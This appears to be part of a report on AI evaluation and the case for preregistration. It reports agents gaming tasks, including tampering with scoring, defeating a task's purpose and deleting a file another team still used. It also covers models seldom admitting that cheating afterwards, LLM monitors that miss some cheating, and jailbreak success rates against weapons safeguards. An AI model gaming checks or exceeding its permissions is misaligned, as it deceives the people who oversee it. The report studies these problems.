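METR's reviews assess one company's argument in depth but do not compare its models with its rivals'. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in early December 2026, runs models from many developers on the same tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data, and promises to publish every result. Developers cannot choose the settings or drop a bad score. Most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out.

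*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

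Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Rates also varied widely within one company, with Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A buyer could have learned this from the developers' own model cards only if all the developers had run the same test.

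The smaller differences are less certain. The overall rate is an average of 25 scenarios, so one scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Running each scenario more times would make the rates for these 25 more precise but would not show how the models behave in other scenarios. The average also does not show where the cheating occurs. A rate of 8% could mean occasional cheating in every scenario, or constant cheating in two and none in the other 23, and a company deciding where to use the model would need to know which.

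In an earlier study, published in July 2026, AISI measured how often five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went beyond the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, for instance by looking up a solution online. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in these tests, but Gray Swan found the reverse for the two companies' best models. Both results can be right, because the models, tasks and definitions of cheating differed. Neither supports a general claim that one company's models are more honest.

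AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. It used a language model to find the cheating and checked that model against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases. If it misses more of one model's cheating than another's, the ranking could change. For example, if two models both cheat in 14% of runs, and it catches 90% of the first model's cheating and 60% of the second's, their measured rates would be 12.6% and 8.4%. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was a poor second check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that they acknowledged having done wrong less than half the time.

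Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse estimate the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating | Benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would get past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once about 51% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers vary in skill. In one set of results from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the people succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. The average rate therefore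 understates the danger from the most skilled attackers.

The table also has gaps, even though it uses a common set of tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has results on 16 benchmarks and Gemini 4 Neon on eight, so a reader can compare the two on eight at most. The gaps may not be due to selective reporting, since both reports were only weeks old when the tracker launched and tests take time to run. But an overall safety ranking based on the available results would compare models on different sets of tests.

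Gray Swan's tests are hard for outsiders to check because they are secret. All 17 benchmarks come from the same organization, so a mistake in how it recognizes cheating or builds its test environments could affect many models' results on several benchmarks at once. Keeping the questions private does not help if models can tell these environments from real work, because a model can recognize a test it has never seen. A second organization with its own scenarios and scoring method would be a better check on these errors than an eighteenth benchmark from Gray Swan.

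## Do preregistration and complete reporting solve the problem?

A developer who sees all the results before deciding which ones matter can usually find some that look good. Preregistration removes this choice by having researchers record their metrics, analysis and decision rule before they see any results. Medical researchers have the most experience with it. Since July 2005, leading medical journals have in principle published new clinical trials only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

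### What happened to heart trials after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had entered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the US government's public registry before publication.

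In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers still found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their declared primary outcome. That success rate of 48% to 56% would have been about the same as before 2000.

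Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary medical care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They found that researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often as before, so tougher competition from existing drugs does not explain the decline.

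Their list of trials suggests two more complications. First, the earlier trials more often measured a stand-in for health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. That difference explains little of the change, because among trials that measured deaths or events such as strokes, successes still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Second, twelve of the later trials had funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers probably registered them after they had begun.

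It is better to compare registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) did this with 165 trials from 32 meta-analyses, each of which combined several trials of one treatment. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits. The odds of a bad outcome, relative to the comparison group, were 19% lower in these trials than in those registered in advance. The 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The unregistered trials were also smaller, and small trials often show larger effects for other reasons. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, but we can't reliably judge by how much from the fall from 57% to 8%.

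### Changing outcomes after registration

Registration limits selective reporting only if researchers report the outcomes they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They looked in each published report for the outcomes that researchers had specified before the trial began, and accepted any change that the researchers disclosed.

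Fifty-eight trials (87%) had undisclosed discrepancies. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes but only 55% of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial, 365 in total, without disclosing that these were new.

The 87% figure includes trials with minor discrepancies, since one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. Goldacre and colleagues also did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite a review in which eight studies examined this question, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where researchers with negative findings tended to omit outcomes and those with positive findings tended to add them.

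Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter, and one, the New England Journal of Medicine, replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. Outsiders could find the changes because the registry was public, but many readers of the journals would never have learned of them.

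Researchers can also edit the registry entry. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) examined 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 55% of them, researchers changed a primary outcome after the study had started, and in 23% the change was major. In 14% of the trials, the change was visible only in earlier versions of the registry entry, because the publication matched the latest one. Readers can therefore catch such changes only if the registry keeps every version and they check the earlier ones.

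### Can preregistration improve a bad test?

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) make the best-known case for preregistration in *The Preregistration Revolution*. Suppose a researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and finds that one has improved. The researcher may then decide that this outcome was the most relevant all along, and may sincerely believe it because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see results as predictable once they are known.

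Readers can correct for five tests if they know there were five, but they can't count the tests a researcher would have chosen had the data looked different (the "forking paths" of an analysis). A plan fixed in advance solves both problems, because the data can no longer influence the choice of test. Nosek and colleagues ask researchers to make clear which results they predicted, while leaving them free to explore. They acknowledge that the case for preregistration was strong in theory but lacked sufficient experimental evidence.

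The psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reply in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as its link to the theory behind it. If a random prediction comes true, having recorded it beforehand does not make the underlying theory any better. They also see little reason to expect that filling in a registration form will help researchers develop better theories.

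Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor measure. Suppose a developer registers the claim that its next model will be more truthful and names TruthfulQA as the test. Scores on that benchmark closely track general capability, so a larger model would probably pass, and registering the claim would not make the result better evidence of progress on truthfulness specifically.

Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a reply by a supporter of preregistration, accepts that preregistration cannot make up for weak theory but argues that its main purpose is to protect researchers from their own biases. Even astrophysicists, who have much stronger theories than psychologists, often hide the real data from analysts until the analysis is fixed. Psychologists could do that too, so preregistration is one of several possible protections against bias.

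A more technical objection is that the plan itself can be wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) argues that strictly following a faulty plan can produce invalid results, and that departing from it can correct the error. Preregistration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid analysis. This is a good reason to allow changes to the plan, but readers still need to know about them.

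In Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to decide when selection after the fact does harm. By her definition, a claim has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Searching many results usually makes a test less severe, but not always. Suppose police compare DNA from a crime scene with a million profiles, each with a one in a billion chance of a false match. The chance of any false match in the whole search is about 0.1%, so a match is strong evidence even though nobody named the suspect in advance.

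By the same reasoning, Anthropic did not need to preregister its search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models. Once people have confirmed that a model entered a real company's system, the number of transcripts they searched does not make the finding doubtful. But a 1-point gain on one of fifty benchmarks is doubtful, because with that many benchmarks, at least one will often show such a gain by chance.

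### How closely researchers follow their plans

Preregistration's early record in psychology was poor. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 27 studies that a leading psychology journal had marked as preregistered between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none.

Later studies found similar problems. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), a study of sports science, found that more than two thirds of preregistered articles included hypotheses missing from their registrations. It also cites an analysis of 459 preregistered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. Peer reviewers seldom catch these discrepancies. In a sample of 201 preregistered articles with public review histories, only 18% of reviewers or editors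 mentioned the registration.

If researchers do not follow their plans, registration may make little difference to their results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but no fewer positive results and no smaller effects. Earlier comparisons had found large differences; in one, 44% of registered reports had a positive first result, compared with 96% of ordinary studies. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect data, so researchers gain much less from a positive result. *Preregistration in practice* excluded registered reports, which may explain much of the disagreement.

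Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, is an unusual test case because most scientists expect it to find nothing. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report significant results in 16% of preregistered parapsychology studies and 46.6% of others. If psychic powers do not exist, one properly conducted test per study would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Preregistration may therefore have removed most of the false positives but not all, though researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

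Preregistration seems to work better when the analysis plan is detailed. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines economics trials for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. Registrations often had no analysis plan, or one too vague to constrain the researchers. In the working paper, which covers 15,992 test results, registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. An AI developer's promise to "report coding performance" would probably achieve little. A useful plan would name the benchmark version, harness, number of attempts, rivals and rule for excluding tasks.

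### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have proposed preregistration several times, with little effect on common practice. In 2021, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer wrote lists of questions for researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and argued for registered reports (*Preregistering NLP research*). Other researchers held preregistration workshops at two major AI conferences, ICCV 2019 and NeurIPS 2021. In early 2023, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux saw no sign that the workshops had changed practice (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*).

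Part of the difficulty is deciding when to register. Clinical trials have a clear deadline, because researchers can register before assigning the first patient to a treatment. NLP researchers mostly reuse existing datasets, which they and others have already studied. Søgaard and colleagues point out that if registration had to come before data collection, each dataset could support only one preregistered study. But they say more new test sets would be welcome anyway, because reusing the same benchmarks encourages researchers to fit their methods to those benchmarks.

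Experiments in machine learning are also easier to repeat in private. Suppose a developer checks a model on 20 metrics, finds one apparent improvement that is due to chance, and only then registers that metric. If the official test uses the same questions and settings, the improvement will probably appear again. With new questions, the chance of another false positive falls back to 5%. Registration therefore works much better when someone else holds the test questions.

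*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering in two steps. Before training, researchers record what they want to predict, how they will divide the data, which metrics they will use, and which other models they will compare with theirs. They register again after choosing a final model but before running it on the test data. Researchers may look at the data beforehand, for instance to find missing values, but not to see which features predict the outcome.

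An earlier study, which tried to predict how often people would repost a social media message, shows why the first step matters. Accuracy was close to 100% when the researchers asked only whether a message would get at least ten reposts, but when they predicted the number of reposts, the model explained about 35% of the variation. Few messages get ten reposts, so a model can be accurate by always answering "no". If 1% of messages do, that model is right 99% of the time. A researcher who tried both versions could report the first as a success and leave out the second.

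Hofman and colleagues tested their form by asking machine learning researchers to use it in a practice exercise and then interviewing them. Without the form, several might have overestimated their model's performance. But the study had no comparison group, and participants had little reason to exaggerate in a practice exercise.

### Training towards a registered metric

Preregistration limits the choice of results after testing, but not what a developer does to the model beforehand. For example, a developer could announce a year before release that it will judge its next model by MMLU, and then add exam-style questions to the training data. It could follow its plan exactly and still report a statistically significant gain that mostly reflected familiarity with multiple-choice tests. A correction for multiple comparisons would not help, because the developer made only one comparison.

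Registering ten metrics instead of one would not prevent overoptimization, since the developer could train for all ten. Early registration might make the problem worse by giving engineers a fixed list of targets.

Clinical trials are less exposed to this problem. A drug company cannot redesign a drug halfway through a trial to suit the registered outcome, and outcomes such as survival matter in themselves. AI developers keep changing their models until release, and most benchmarks are only proxies. The closest equivalent would be for a developer to finish the model before an outside evaluator registers the tests, runs them on questions the developer has never seen, and publishes every result. The developer could still train for the kinds of test it expects, as it could with secret random tests.

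### Safety thresholds as advance commitments

AI developers already make a similar commitment in their safety frameworks, which set capability levels such as OpenAI's High and Critical. Like a preregistration, a framework is public before the developer tests a new model, so outsiders can check the developer's later decision against it. It also commits the developer to act on the result, whereas a trial registration mainly commits researchers to an analysis.

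The main difference is that a capability level usually doesn't specify which test scores would show that a model has reached it. Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has an independent 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt. The model would score about 20% if the developer allows one attempt per task and about 67% if it allows five. A developer that hasn't fixed the number of attempts can therefore choose whether the model reaches the threshold.

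A developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none, unlike researchers testing a drug, who usually hope to find an effect. The developer may be tempted to make that result more likely by giving the model poor tools, little time or weak instructions. A plan for such tests should therefore name the tests and also set a minimum effort to bring out the model's abilities.

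Developers can revise their own thresholds, as Anthropic did between its February and August risk reports. Revisions can be reasonable, since understanding of the risks changes. A developer could make them easier to judge by publishing every earlier version, as a trial registry does, along with the test results it had seen before each change.

Nosek and colleagues also suggest that when researchers can foresee a problem with their analysis, they can register a decision tree that specifies what they will do if it arises. This method would suit these frameworks, since saturated tests are a foreseeable problem for AI developers. A framework could state in advance that if a model solves nearly every task in a test, the developer will treat the model as having reached the threshold unless harder tests show otherwise. Without such a rule, the developer has to decide what a saturated test means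 once it has a model ready for release.

### What reporting standards can add

Preregistration deals with choices made before testing, while other proposals deal with what developers publish afterwards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a short standard form for a model's results. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that collects published results from many sources and marks what is missing. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, a record of how people checked the benchmark and what they found.

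| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What a developer could still do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Results with no metric or prompt stated | Fill in the form with only its best results | Sample cards for three models |
| Evaluation Cards | Missing settings and conflicting scores | Leave out tests it never published | Live tool covering 5,816 models |
| Per-item results | Averages that outsiders cannot check | Withhold whole benchmarks or model variants | Shared repository, with averages only for some results |
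| Audit trails | Faulty or leaked test questions | Choose which audited benchmarks to report | A proposal, with some audits by developers |

An EvalCard lists the abilities a developer tested, the benchmark and metric for each, and the results of any safety tests. It also has a column for the score without worked examples in the prompt, so readers can compare models under the same condition. Dhar and colleagues' sample card for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has this score for only four of ten benchmarks. The blanks are useful because they show readers which comparisons they cannot make.

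Dhar and colleagues wanted EvalCards to be easy to fill in, so they do not prescribe benchmarks or require developers to report every result. A developer that ran 50 tests could therefore fill in a card correctly with only its ten best results. STREAM, a standard that began with chemical and biological tests, also sets out what developers should include about evaluations in their model reports. According to Reuel and colleagues' comparison of reporting tools, neither EvalCards nor STREAM stores the underlying test runs or monitors what developers publish.

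Reuel and colleagues used their tool to audit about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents the tool does not cover, so the audit measures how easily readers can find this information, not whether developers recorded it.

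The tool also shows that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among the groups of results that came from more than one organization, 51.9% differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these differences. Outsiders may also be more likely to repeat tests whose results they doubt, so the rate of such differences across all published scores could be lower.

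Part of the solution is to trace every score to a specific test. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a smaller set of problems. A reader might mistakenly compare it with another model's score on the full MATH benchmark, which is a different test.

Per-item results give more detail than averages by showing how a model did on each question. Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that supplies test results to Evaluation Cards, can store both. Outsiders can use per-item results to measure how often two models make the same mistakes, estimate how much of a top score is luck, and recalculate every score after someone finds a faulty question, none of which is possible with an average alone. Publishing the questions could let them leak into training data, but an evaluator could release a numbered list showing which questions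 the model got right, without their text.

Ganhotra's audit trail addresses errors in the benchmark, which all the other remedies would leave in place. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a more reliable test of coding, but in February 2026 it advised against using the benchmark for the strongest models. Some of its tests rejected correct solutions because of requirements that weren't in the task description, and some tasks had probably leaked into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks were broken too.

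By then, the top score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have accepted wrong solutions, and the model may have passed others by remembering unstated requirements from its training data. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Ganhotra would require leaderboards to disclose what reviewers found and how leaks were handled. When part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, leaderboards would also have to report a second score on the sound tasks.

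None of these formats would reveal a test that a developer ran but never mentioned. Reuel and colleagues' tool draws on published material and leaves commitments made before a test to preregistration systems. Someone would have to require developers to use such a system. Medical journals could enforce a registration rule by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Even so, among the trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample known to have started after the rule took effect, researchers had registered only 52% in advance. AI companies announce results on their own websites and do not need a journal's approval. The organizations that run the tests are best placed to require registration. Leaderboard operators could require developers to list every variant before testing it, and could then publish each variant's score.
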